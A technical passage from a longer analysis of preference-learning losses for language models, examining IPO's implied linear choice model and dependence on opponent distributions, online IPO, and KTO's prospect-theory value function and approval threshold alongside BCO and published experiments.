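The IPO loss is (d − 1/(2τ))². It pulls every winner towards a log-ratio margin of 1/(2τ) over the loser.

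Azar and colleagues prove that this loss has a unique minimum if μ covers exactly the responses that the reference policy can produce. Their counterexample has three responses, only two of which appear in comparisons. The loss fixes the odds between those two but does not constrain the probability of the third. A language model can produce far more responses than any data set contains, so its behaviour on the rest depends on where training started and how the network generalises.

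### A straight-line choice model

The procedure that gave DPO's link function also works here. The average cost of a pair is

η(d − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − η)(d + 1/(2τ))².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

d = (2η − 1)/(2τ), or, solved for the preference probability, η = ½ + τd.

This is the linear choice model, in which the noise difference is uniform between −1/(2τ) and 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1, the best margin for an 80% majority is 3, which multiplies the reference odds by 20. The best margin for a unanimous preference is 5, which multiplies them by 148. DPO's best margin for an 80% majority is 13.9 at β = 0.1.

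A straight line cannot describe a whole population of choices for long, because probabilities stop at one. Under the linear model, the preference probability of a over c must equal

η(a, b) + η(b, c) − ½.

Two steps of 80% give the impossible 110% win rate mentioned earlier. Weaker preferences take more steps to exceed 100%. If 60% prefer each response in a chain to the next, the linear model can fit six responses, but a seventh would raise the top response's predicted win rate over the bottom one to 110%.

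The linear model cannot fit even annotators who never make a mistake. If they rank a above b above c and always pick the higher-ranked response, the best margin for each of the three pairs is 1/(2τ). The margins cannot all equal this, because the margin for a over c is the sum of the other two. With equal numbers of comparisons, minimizing IPO's loss gives margins of 1/(3τ) for a over b, 1/(3τ) for b over c and 2/(3τ) for a over c. Under the linear model, these correspond to preference probabilities of 83%, 83% and 117%.

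The model and the loss still conflict if the line is capped at 100%. In a capped model, a unanimous preference allows any margin of 1/(2τ) or more, but IPO penalises margins above 1/(2τ). *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) points out that a judgement in favour of a response can therefore reduce its margin. With the three ranked responses, if the data contain only a's win over b and b's win over c, both margins are 1/(2τ) and a leads c by 1/τ. Adding a judgement that a is better than c reduces this lead to 2/(3τ).

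### Reported strength with normal noise

A squared loss also arises in a family of models that Bareilles and colleagues describe, in which annotators report how much they prefer one response to another. Each report is a number c, positive if they prefer y and negative if they prefer y'. In one of these models, c follows a normal distribution centred on the margin d, so the negative log-likelihood of a report is ½(c − d)² plus a constant, and maximum likelihood is ordinary least squares. This model suits data in which people give such numbers. Bareilles and colleagues mention a variant of DPO that obtains them by asking annotators what they would be willing to pay.

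IPO's loss has this form if we treat every choice of y as a report of a strength of exactly 1/(2τ) and every choice of y' as a report of −1/(2τ). The loss penalises large margins because an annotator who reports a strength of 5 has given evidence against a margin of 8. But normally distributed strengths would not take only two values. If annotators have such strengths in mind and the data set records only the sign, the choices follow Thurstone's model, and IPO would shrink the differences between strong preferences. With a standard deviation of one, margins of 2 and 3 correspond to majorities of 97.7% and 99.9%, but IPO's best margins for them would be almost the same, at 95% and 99.7% of the target.

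### Does IPO bypass Bradley–Terry?

Azar and colleagues are right that IPO's objective depends only on the preference probabilities, whatever produced them. An average win rate can be computed for annotators who follow Bradley–Terry, for a mixture of groups with opposite tastes, and for cyclic preferences. For example, if a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 80% of the time, and μ is uniform, all three have a win rate of one half and IPO returns the reference policy.

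IPO needs the linear model only if its margins must reproduce the preference probability of each pair. In the earlier case, where all three pairs have a preference of 80%, a uniform μ gives average win rates of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so the margins are 0.2/τ, 0.2/τ and 0.4/τ. The linear link function converts these to 70%, 70% and 90% instead of 80% for each pair, but the margins are still exact as differences in average win rate. If the linear model holds, they are correct in both senses. They also no longer depend on μ, because y's win rate is then higher than that of y' by the same number of percentage points against every opponent. Similarly, DPO needs Bradley–Terry only if its margins must reproduce the pairwise probabilities.

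IPO is closer to DPO than the word "bypass" suggests. Like IPO's loss, DPO's is defined for any preference probabilities. When both responses are drawn independently from μ, the minima of the two losses also rank responses in the same order. This is because, at DPO's minimum, the fitted Bradley–Terry model correctly predicts each response's average win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The two losses differ in how they turn win rates into margins.

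Suppose Bradley–Terry holds and people prefer a to b in 91% of judgements, b to c in 91% and a to c in 99%. The steps in value from c to b and from b to a are then equal, at log 10, or about 2.30. DPO gives both steps a margin of 2.30/β, whichever responses are the opponents. The table shows IPO's margins, multiplied by τ, for three choices of μ.

| Share of a, b and c in μ | Margin of a over b, times τ | Margin of b over c, times τ |
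|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% (mostly weak opponents) | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% (mostly strong opponents) | 0.38 | 0.15 |

The order is right in every row, but the relative size of the gaps between responses depends on the opponents. The more differently two responses perform against the opponents in the data, the further apart IPO places them. When most opponents are weak, a and b both beat them nearly every time, so IPO places a and b close together.

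The compression can be severe among the best responses. For example, two good responses might win 99.9% and 99% of their comparisons with a large pool of equally mediocre ones. Under Bradley–Terry, 91% of people would then prefer the better of the two. If the data contains few comparisons between the two, their average win rates differ by only about 0.009, and at τ = 0.1 IPO raises the odds of the better response against the other by 9%. If the data compared the two only with each other, the target margin would be 4.1, and the odds would rise about sixtyfold.

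### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandits, toy problems with a handful of actions and no prompt. In one experiment, the data were three comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. DPO ended up choosing only a at every value of τ. IPO kept some probability on all three actions and stayed closer to the reference policy as τ grew. With a uniform reference policy, the margins of 1/(3τ) derived above imply probabilities for a, b and c of 45%, 32% and 23% at τ = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at τ = 0.1.

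In another experiment, one action never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove its probability to zero regardless of τ, while IPO lowered it gradually. But the data set printed for this experiment does not fit that description, because it contains one win for a over b, one win for b over a and no comparison with c. On those data, both losses are minimized when the margin between a and b is zero, and neither constrains c.

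The most elaborate case had four actions with known preference probabilities. The first three formed a cycle, in which the first beat the second 99% of the time, and the fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth action and DPO favoured the first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the 99% preference. But the fourth action has an average win rate of 69%, compared with 50% for the first. If all pairs meet equally often, the exact minimum of DPO's loss also favours the fourth action, so the reported difference probably comes from how the run sampled the pairs or optimised the policy. All these experiments support the claim that τ controls how far IPO moves from the reference policy, but they are much weaker evidence that the two losses rank different responses highest.

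### Votes as strength of preference

IPO treats the share of votes as the strength of a preference. If 55% of people vote against an insulting answer and care intensely, while the other 45% vote for it but hardly care, the best margin for that pair is 0.05/τ. If 95% have a faint preference for one of two synonyms, the best margin is 0.45/τ, nine times as large. The Bradley–Terry model also derives strength from votes, but does so through a theory about noise. In IPO, it follows from the decision to maximise win rates, which gives every vote the same weight.

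Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of preference data sets either had a single rater or released only the aggregated preference. With one judgement per pair, IPO gives each pair, taken on its own, a target margin of 1/(2τ), whether the preference is slight or overwhelming. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, criticises IPO for this uniform target, which exaggerates slight preferences and damps strong ones. His alternative estimates the strength of each preference with a reward model and adjusts DPO's loss accordingly. He reports that it outperformed IPO and DPO at summarising Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter model.

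Rho's description is exact if every pair can have its own margin. When a network has to treat similar pairs alike, the judgements on those pairs average out, and the margin can reflect the share of votes. This can't happen if the data set records only the majority's choice, because 55% and 95% majorities are recorded identically. IPO then estimates the share of opponents to which a majority prefers the response.

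### Who the opponents were

A win rate also depends on the distribution of opponents. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that IPO preserves the order of the responses for every opponent distribution μ if preferences are strongly transitive. Strong transitivity means that whenever i ranks above j and j above k, the preference for i over k is at least as strong as the preferences for i over j and for j over k. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model both satisfy this condition. It ensures that a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so any weighted average of the results agrees with the ranking.

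Without strong transitivity, the guarantees no longer hold. For any μ fixed in advance, IPO fails to give the majority winner the highest probability under some preferences, and fails to preserve a consistent majority ranking under others. For some preferences, changing μ can move the best response to any rank except the last. A suitable μ can still give the majority winner the highest probability. If nearly all opponents are copies of the majority winner, its win rate is close to one half, while every other response usually loses to it and has a win rate below one half. Chen and colleagues argue that moderately favourable distributions are realistic, because a well-trained model produces good responses more often than a uniform sampler would. The developer still has to choose μ before knowing the preferences, and Chen and colleagues leave methods for doing so to later work.

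Stronger opponents can also make the policy more extreme. Chen and colleagues show that, under strong transitivity, moving μ towards the top of the ranking widens the margin between two responses if the better one gains most of its advantage against highly ranked opponents. In the table above, moving from uniform to mostly strong opponents widens the margin between a and b from 0.30/τ to 0.38/τ, but narrows the margin between b and c, which differ mainly against weaker opponents. Under Bradley–Terry, the condition holds among the good responses when they are few and well separated, and many bad ones rank below them. A developer who replaces old samples with samples from a better model can therefore expect IPO to concentrate the policy on the best few responses and reduce diversity.

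Like Proposition 3, all these results assume independent sampling from μ, but many data sets are not built that way. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained the model Gemma-2B with IPO on survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question and country, they used the most popular option as the winner and another option, chosen at random, as the loser. They say they aim to align the model with each country's distribution of answers, but a policy has zero loss on such pairs if it puts the most popular option 1/(2τ) above all the others and ties the others. With four options, τ = 0.5 and a uniform reference policy, that policy gives the most popular option a probability of 48% and each of the others 17%, both when people's choices split 45%, 40%, 10% and 5% and when 97% of people choose the first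 option.

Ramesh and colleagues mainly compared plain IPO with a version that gives more weight to countries on which the model does badly. Their version improved the worst country's loss and accuracy. Both methods used the same pairs, so this comparison is still valid.

Missing comparisons can still distort IPO's ranking when judgements are noisy. In the example with 80% on all three pairs, suppose the data compare a only with b and c, and never b with c. IPO then sets a's margin over each at 0.3/τ, so b and c tie, although 80% of people prefer b to c. The win-rate objective would not produce a tie for any μ that includes all three responses.

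### The policy as its own opponent

One way to avoid an arbitrary μ is to let the policy supply the opponents. In online IPO, which Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, introduced, both responses come from the current policy and a trained preference model judges them. Training comes to rest when

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(w(y)/τ),

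where w(y) is now the average win rate against π itself. Calandriello and colleagues prove that this policy is the Nash equilibrium of a game. Two players each choose a policy and score the probability that their response wins, minus τ times the KL divergence of their own policy from the reference, plus τ times that of the opponent's. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. They also show that the expected gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as self-play, in which a policy improves against a copy of itself.

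An earlier algorithm, Nash-MD-PG, searches for such equilibria by drawing the opponent's response from a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. IPO-MD draws both responses from that mixture and has the same resting point as Nash-MD-PG. DPO has no such general link to the game. When there are only two possible responses, online DPO and online IPO share a resting point only if people are evenly split between those responses.

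Calandriello and colleagues compared the online methods on summarising articles, using a 770-million-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter preference model. PaLM 2, the language model used as judge, preferred online IPO's summaries to those of online DPO and of a hinge loss on log-ratios 60.8% of the time each, and to Nash-MD-PG's 62.1% of the time. Online IPO and IPO-MD were statistically indistinguishable. Each pairwise loss used the preference model's estimated probability instead of a single vote, so all of them included information about strength of preference. These results favour the squared loss on one task with one size of model, but they don't show whether the linear model describes annotators well.

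Existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee that repeated training reaches it. Chen and colleagues analyse a developer who works in rounds, solving IPO exactly each time and then collecting new comparisons. A share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how far the reference policy follows the current one. For a cycle of three responses in which each majority exceeds one half by m, the balanced policy is unstable if

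α² + λ²m²/(3τ²) > 1.

When majorities are 80%, the reference policy is fixed (α = 0) and all samples come from the current policy (λ = 1), the rounds oscillate for any τ below about 0.17. At τ = 0.1, the left-hand side is 3, and taking half the samples from the fixed source reduces it to 0.75.

When preferences are consistent, the risk is that small advantages accumulate if the developer replaces the reference policy with the current policy after every round (α = 1). With two responses and a 51% majority, each round adds 0.01/τ to the margin, so the probability of the majority's choice approaches 1. With a fixed reference policy, the margin would stay at 0.01/τ.

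Chen and colleagues simulated these rounds on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rate responses on several attributes. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, they picked an attribute at random and passed the difference in ratings through the logistic function. This gave 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Oscillation in the cyclic cases and concentration in the transitive ones increased with α and λ/τ. The policies were lists of four probabilities, and cycles could arise only because different pairs used different attributes. The simulations therefore illustrate the theory but don't show how often a language model would behave this way.

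## KTO's value function from prospect theory

Unlike DPO, SLiC and IPO, which learn from pairs of responses, KTO learns from single responses, each labelled "desirable" or "undesirable", for example by a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Its loss contains a curve modelled on prospect theory. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, present the method as maximising the utility that people get from a model's responses, rather than the likelihood of their preferences, as DPO does. KTO keeps only part of prospect theory, and its loss does not imply a choice model. With a fixed reference point, it sorts responses into those that enough people approve of and those that too few people approve of.

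### Gains, losses and perceived chances

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979 to explain why people choosing between gambles do not maximise their expected winnings. In their expanded 1992 version, a gamble's appeal depends on a value function and a weighting function.

The value function measures an outcome z against a reference point z₀, such as a person's current wealth:

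v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains (z ≥ z₀), and

v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α for losses (z < z₀).

Tversky and Kahneman offered people monetary gambles and asked what sure amount they valued equally. The median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. Because α is below one, the curve flattens away from the reference point, so going from $0 to $100 matters more than going from $100 to $200. Because λ is above one, a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, which is known as loss aversion.

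The weighting function replaces the true chances with perceived ones. A common form turns a probability a into

a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ lies between 0 and 1 for most people. With γ = 0.6, a 1% chance counts as 5.8% and an 80% chance as 60%. The function applies to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, give the example of a gamble that pays $50 with a probability of 60% and $100 with a probability of 20%. Suppose a player perceives the 20% chance of winning $100 as 30% but sees the 80% chance of winning at least $50 correctly. The $100 prize then has a weight of 0.3 and the $50 prize has the remaining 0.5.

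Another of their gambles has an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. Its expected value is $60, but most people would accept far less to give it up. With the median parameters, the value function alone makes the gamble worth about $30. Adding the weighting function with γ = 0.6 for both gains and losses reduces this to less than a dollar.

### A value is not a choice probability

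Prospect theory ranks options by their total value. A person who follows it exactly always picks the higher-ranked option, so η is zero or one, except in ties. To predict that 80% of judgements favour one response, the theory needs an additional rule that turns values into choice probabilities.

One candidate rule for turning values into preference probabilities is to apply the logistic function to their difference. With the median parameters, people would prefer +2 to +1 in 70% of judgements, +0.5 to −0.5 in 85%, and −1 to −2 in 87%. The outcomes in each pair are one unit apart, so the preference probability depends on where the pair lies relative to the reference point. The cumulative normal curve would give different percentages, and the value function gives no reason to prefer either rule.

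For outcomes without risk, this combination is the Bradley–Terry model with v(z) as the value of a response. Bradley–Terry already allows that value to be any number, so the value function adds a constraint only if z is measured independently. Prospect theory's distinctive predictions concern gambles, and an annotator who reads a finished response isn't facing one. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people perceive the quality of text.

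### The KTO loss

In KTO, the outcome is the log-ratio r of a response. The value of a labelled response is

λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if the label is "desirable", and

λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the label is "undesirable".

The loss subtracts this value from λ_D or λ_U, whichever applies to the example, and averages the result over all examples. The developer chooses β and the two weights, λ_D and λ_U, which both default to 1. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy. The table compares these ingredients with those of the 1992 version of prospect theory.

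| Ingredient | Prospect theory | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Money | Log-ratio |
| Value function | Power curve | Logistic curve |
| Reference point | Often current wealth | Estimated KL divergence |
| Perceived probability | Weighting function | None |
| Extra weight on losses | Outcomes below the reference point | Responses labelled "undesirable" |

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power curve with a logistic one because the power curve's exponent made training numerically unstable. Both curves flatten for large gains and losses, but the logistic curve flattens much faster. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 function, the slope at a gain of 100 is still 58% of the slope at a gain of 1. In KTO with β = 0.1, the slope at 100 is less than one five-thousandth of the slope at 1. A response far from the reference point therefore has almost no effect on training, which gives KTO some tolerance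 of wrong labels. This tolerance would be much weaker with Tversky and Kahneman's curve.

"Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" leaves out prospect theory's weighting function because people do not see a language model's full probability distribution. KTO uses a KL divergence as the reference point, but estimates it because computing it exactly would require sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. To get the estimate, KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. All examples in the batch share the result. The paper acknowledges that this estimate is biased, but argues that a person's reference point would be biased too, because people give too much weight to responses they have recently judged.

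The change to loss aversion is more fundamental. Prospect theory uses a single curve that rises across all outcomes, whereas KTO's curve rises for a desirable response and falls for an undesirable one. A desirable response whose log-ratio is below z₀ counts as a loss, yet it has the weight λ_D. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect this discrepancy to disappear by the end of training, when every desirable response should be above z₀ and every undesirable one below it. This can't happen if people disagree about a response, because it then has both labels.

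The recommended weights also go against the theory. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues found it generally best to keep

λ_D·n_D / (λ_U·n_U)

between 1 and 1.5. After adjusting for the number of examples, gains therefore count at least as much as losses, whereas the median person in 1992 gave losses more than twice the weight. They suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and say that extra weight on undesirable examples may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

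### The approval threshold

To find what the loss assumes about people, hold z₀ fixed and consider one response that receives the label "desirable" in a share q of cases. Write s for σ(β(r − z₀)), which rises from 0 to 1 as the log-ratio increases. The average loss is

q·λ_D·(1 − s) + (1 − q)·λ_U·s = q·λ_D + s·[(1 − q)·λ_U − q·λ_D].

This is a straight line in s, so the lowest point is at one end. If

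q > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U),

the line slopes downwards and training pushes the log-ratio up without limit. If q is smaller, training pushes it down without limit. At exactly this approval threshold, the loss is flat.

With equal weights, the threshold is 50%. The optimal log-ratio is infinite for a response with 51% approval and for one with 99%, although the gradient is much weaker for the first. SLiC's hinge also ignores the size of a majority, but it stops at the margin δ. In KTO, only the flattening of the logistic curve and the requirement that probabilities sum to one slow the log-ratio's growth.

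Loss aversion as strong as that found in 1992 (λ_U = 2.25·λ_D) would raise the threshold to 69%, so a response that two thirds of people like would lose probability. The recommended weights have the opposite effect. If the ratio above is 1, the threshold equals the share of desirable labels in the data set, so training favours responses with above-average approval. If only one label in eleven is "desirable", the recommended range puts the threshold between 6% and 9%. This makes sense if the developer has lost most of the positive examples at random. But if users really dislike ten answers out of eleven, KTO will promote an answer that 90% of its readers rejected.

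Suppose a judge calls the response desirable with probability s. With equal weights of 1, KTO's average loss is the probability that the judge disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator. If 60% of annotators approve, a judge who also approves 60% of the time agrees with them in 52% of cases, while one who always approves agrees in 60%. The loss is therefore lowest when the judge always gives the majority's label, whatever the size of the majority. A log-likelihood loss would instead be lowest at s = q, where the judge approves as often as the annotators do.

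### A moving reference point

In training, z₀ changes with the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe this as a safeguard. If the model raises the log-ratio of a desirable response bluntly, the KL divergence rises too and the model makes no progress, so it must learn what specifically makes the response desirable. But for stability they treat z₀ as a constant when they compute each gradient. A change in z₀ therefore affects only how strongly an example pushes its own log-ratio, not the direction of the push, and the approval threshold stays where it was.

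The gradient is largest for responses whose log-ratios are near z₀. Take β = 0.1 and two responses with log-ratios of 20 and −20. The value curve is equally steep at both when z₀ is zero, but 14 times as steep at 20 as at −20 when z₀ is 20. As the policy drifts away from the reference policy and z₀ rises, training therefore does less to suppress responses that are already unlikely and more to promote those that are already favoured.

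Using the exact KL divergence also prevents the policy from raising its own responses above the reference point on average, because the divergence is the average log-ratio of those responses. If the policy produces only one response to a prompt, that response has a log-ratio of exactly z₀, so it is neither a gain nor a loss, however much people like it. This does not hold for the batch estimate, because it uses responses to other prompts.

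### Binary classifier optimisation

If the aim is to recover how many people approve, the obvious remedy is to use a log-likelihood. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, do so. Their method, BCO, has a loss of −log σ(βr − δ) for a thumbs-up and −log σ(δ − βr) for a thumbs-down, where δ is a shift that plays the part of the reference point. The best log-ratio for a response with approval q satisfies

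βr = δ + log(q / (1 − q)).

This loss does imply a model of annotators, in which they approve of a response when its value to them, plus logistic noise, exceeds a common standard δ. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the standard in place of the rival response. A response with 80% approval has a value 1.39 above δ and one with 60% approval has a value 0.41 above it, so the loss distinguishes between them.

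Jung and colleagues derive the method from a link to DPO. Let a be β times the log-ratio of the preferred response and b the same quantity for the rejected one. Then

log(1 + exp(b − a)) < log(1 + exp(−a)) + log(1 + exp(b)).

The left-hand side is DPO's loss, and the right-hand side is the classification loss on the two separate labels. The inequality holds because (1 + exp(−a))(1 + exp(b)) expands to 1 + exp(b − a) plus two positive terms. Subtracting δ from both a and b leaves the DPO loss unchanged, and the sum of those two terms is smallest when δ is midway between a and b. Jung and colleagues therefore set δ to the midpoint between the average scores of thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes the same shift as a way to preserve informative gradients across examples.

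An upper bound on the DPO loss can have its minimum in a different place. Suppose the data compare two responses only with each other, and 80% of people prefer y. Splitting the pairs gives y 80% approval and y' 20%. The classification loss is minimized with y 1.39 above δ and y' 1.39 below it, so β times the margin is 2.77, twice DPO's value. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that margin corresponds to 94% of people preferring y.

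The derivation also assumes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples come from the same distribution of prompts. Jung and colleagues describe a deployed model that writes well and codes badly, so most thumbs-up examples concern writing and most thumbs-down examples concern coding. BCO compensates by weighting each thumbs-down example by the estimated ratio of its prompt's frequency among thumbs-up examples to that among thumbs-down examples. To test this, Jung and colleagues drew most of the desirable responses from one task and most of the undesirable ones from another. When only a quarter of the data consisted of prompts with both kinds of response, KTO and unweighted BCO made the model worse on the second task than it had been before preference training, while BCO with the weighting made it better.

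KTO's approval threshold may explain that failure. If nearly every label for one type of prompt is "undesirable", nearly every response to such prompts falls below the threshold, including the best available.

### Splitting pairs into labels

Most public data sets contain comparisons, so Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into two examples, labelling the winner "desirable" and the loser "undesirable". They call this assumption naive. It treats the better of two terrible answers as good and the worse of two excellent answers as bad.

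After this conversion, q is the share of a response's comparisons that it wins. If opponents come from a fixed distribution, this is the response's average win rate, the quantity that IPO turns into margins. KTO with equal weights depends only on whether q exceeds one half, so the middle response in the earlier example with 80% on all three pairs lies on the threshold if all pairs are equally common. As with IPO, q depends on the opponents, so a mediocre response will exceed the threshold if the data mostly compare it with bad ones.

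The next table shows how often the policy ends up producing the majority's choice when there are only two responses. The reference policy makes them equally likely, β is 1, and z₀ stays at zero for KTO.

| Majority | DPO | BCO on split pairs | KTO, equal weights | KTO, λ_D = 1.5·λ_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 100% | 55% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 100% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
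| 80% | 80% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is less extreme for small majorities because the threshold there is 40%. In a 55% to 45% split, both responses exceed the threshold, so training promotes both. Since their probabilities must add up to one, training settles on a compromise between them. As with SLiC's regularisation term, the policy then reflects the size of small majorities, but how it does so depends on the developer's settings.

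Labels collected directly as thumbs-up or thumbs-down avoid the problems of splitting preference pairs, but they depend on how strict annotators are as well as what they prefer. Suppose everyone prefers a to b, but half of the annotators are lenient and approve of both, while the other half are strict and approve of neither. Both responses then have 50% approval, so the labels don't show the unanimous preference. In a direct comparison, an annotator's strictness affects both responses equally and cancels out.

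### Two theorems about preferences

Ethayarajh and colleagues give two theorems to explain why KTO might do better than DPO even on data that began as pairs. Theorem 4.2 is about adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt. This changes neither the Bradley–Terry preference probabilities nor the best policy, but it does change the values if the reference point stays fixed. For example, if β = 1 and z₀ = 0, two responses with rewards of 1 and 0 have values of 0.73 and 0.50. Adding 2 to both rewards changes the values to 0.95 and 0.88, while the probability of preferring the first response stays at 73%. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that preference likelihood alone doesn't identify the values.

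The theorem's result depends on a condition on the reference point, which the current wording states as an assumption. In the paper's general framework, the reference point is an average reward over other responses, so adding 2 to every reward also adds 2 to the reference point and leaves every value unchanged. The theorem is right that comparisons can't reveal whether two responses are both good or both bad, which is a good reason to ask people whether they approve of a response. But it gives no reason to expect KTO to do better on split pairs, because the labels then contain only information already in the comparisons.

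Theorem 4.3 concerns a pair on which a majority p prefers y_a and the rest prefer y_b. DPO's best margin, derived earlier, gives the policy odds of

π(y_a) / π(y_b) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β) · π₀(y_a) / π₀(y_b).

If the reference policy favours y_b strongly enough, y_b remains the more likely response under DPO. With p = 0.6, β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.2 for y_a and 0.8 for y_b, the odds of y_a rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and DPO's policy still produces y_b, the minority's choice, 73% of the time. By contrast, a KTO update with equal weights always raises the likelihood of y_a relative to y_b.

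Both statements are correct, but they compare different things. DPO's first updates also raise the relative likelihood of y_a in this example, but DPO stops when the margin matches the majority, while KTO goes on. The case against DPO is also weaker at the usual β of 0.1, where a 60% majority multiplies the odds of y_a over y_b by 1.5¹⁰. The reference policy would have to favour y_b by more than about 58 to 1 for DPO to still prefer y_b. Two long texts can easily differ that much in probability, especially if one is longer, but the probability of an exact string is then a poor guide to what kind of answer the model will give.

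The version of the theorem published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 made a stronger claim, that the optimal KTO policy strictly produces the majority's choice. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that they have since revised proofs and wording but left the theoretical claims unchanged. A statement about the direction of an update is nevertheless weaker than one about the optimum. If z₀ stays fixed, the stronger claim holds in the limit of endless training. If the optimum instead takes into account that z₀ depends on the policy, it can fail. For split pairs with equal weights of 1, the average loss from the two labels is

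1 − (2p − 1)·[σ(β(r_a − z₀)) − σ(β(r_b − z₀))].

With β = 1 and a reference policy that makes both responses equally likely, the bracket is largest when the policy produces y_a about 99.5% of the time. Since p appears only outside the bracket, this policy is best whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

Ethayarajh and colleagues take the theorem to suggest that KTO handles intransitive feedback better in the worst case, but the theorem covers disagreement over two responses, and an intransitive cycle needs at least three. They are more cautious about fairness, noting that KTO settles contradictory preferences in favour of the majority, which conflicts with many theories of fairness. They add that KTO could make people's preferences more uniform if developers used it widely.

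### The experiments of 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a family they call human-aware losses. Such a loss takes a log-ratio, subtracts the average log-ratio of some reference responses, and applies a value function that never decreases and is concave for gains. DPO and PPO-Clip, the usual reinforcement learning objective, also belong to this family. In DPO, the reference response is the losing one and the value function is log σ, which is concave for losses as well.

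The definition is broad enough that even a straight line satisfies it, and it doesn't require losses to count more than gains. SLiC does not meet it because it scores responses without a reference policy. A hinge on log-ratios, the version that Tang and colleagues analysed, would fit. IPO's squared loss does not fit in the same way, because its implied value falls once the margin passes the target. "Human-aware" therefore describes a mathematical form. Ethayarajh and colleagues say they chose the term by analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, and they don't claim that a simple loss is fully aware of human behaviour.

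Their first experiment compared two human-aware losses, DPO and a simplified PPO, with SLiC and a form of supervised fine-tuning. They trained seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on a mixture of three preference data sets, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with those that would have served as fine-tuning targets. The human-aware losses did at least as well as the other two methods at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters or more. The two pairs of methods differ in many ways, so the result gives little evidence about which feature mattered. The simplified PPO used rewards of only +1 and −1 and still matched DPO on every model except the largest, which encouraged them to try labels on single responses.

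The KTO model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on UltraFeedback, a data set of machine-written judgements. The table shows results on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
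| KTO without z₀ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with log σ as the value function | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line as the value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with λ_D = 0.5 and λ_U = 1 | 47.0 | 30.5 |

KTO led DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests the test had 200 questions. If so, each score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Chance would then not easily explain the lead over DPO, but it could explain the four-point effect of removing z₀. On TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, KTO scored lower than DPO, 31.2 to 36.5.

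Replacing the logistic curve with log σ turns KTO into a log-likelihood of single labels, and this lowered its GSM8K score by 11 points. The curve that flattens for losses did better, as prospect theory would suggest, though a loss function that ignores hard examples might also help because some labels are wrong. The ablation in the last row comes closest to the loss aversion estimated in 1992, since it counts undesirable examples twice as heavily. It scored 22 points lower than the default on BIG-Bench Hard. Its approval threshold is 67%, so training would lower the probability of both responses in any pair where preferences split more evenly than two to one.

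Other experiments support the practical claim that KTO does not need pairs. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still outperformed its DPO counterpart after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples and set λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. Since they discarded the examples at random, this setting corresponds to an approval threshold of 43% in the original data. In a human evaluation with 214 comparisons per method, people preferred KTO's answers to human-written targets 73% of the time and DPO's 62% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65% and 60%, and the difference was not significant.

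### Later results

Within months, Jung and colleagues reported less favourable results for KTO. On Anthropic's data set of helpful and harmless dialogues, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO. With the shift δ, the log-likelihood matched or exceeded DPO in some settings, which seems to conflict with the poor result for log σ in the table above. When Jung and colleagues simulated user feedback from ratings of single responses, KTO failed to improve a 1.6-billion-parameter model in two of three cases, while BCO improved it in all three. The two groups used different models, data and reference points, so it remains unclear which curve shape is better.

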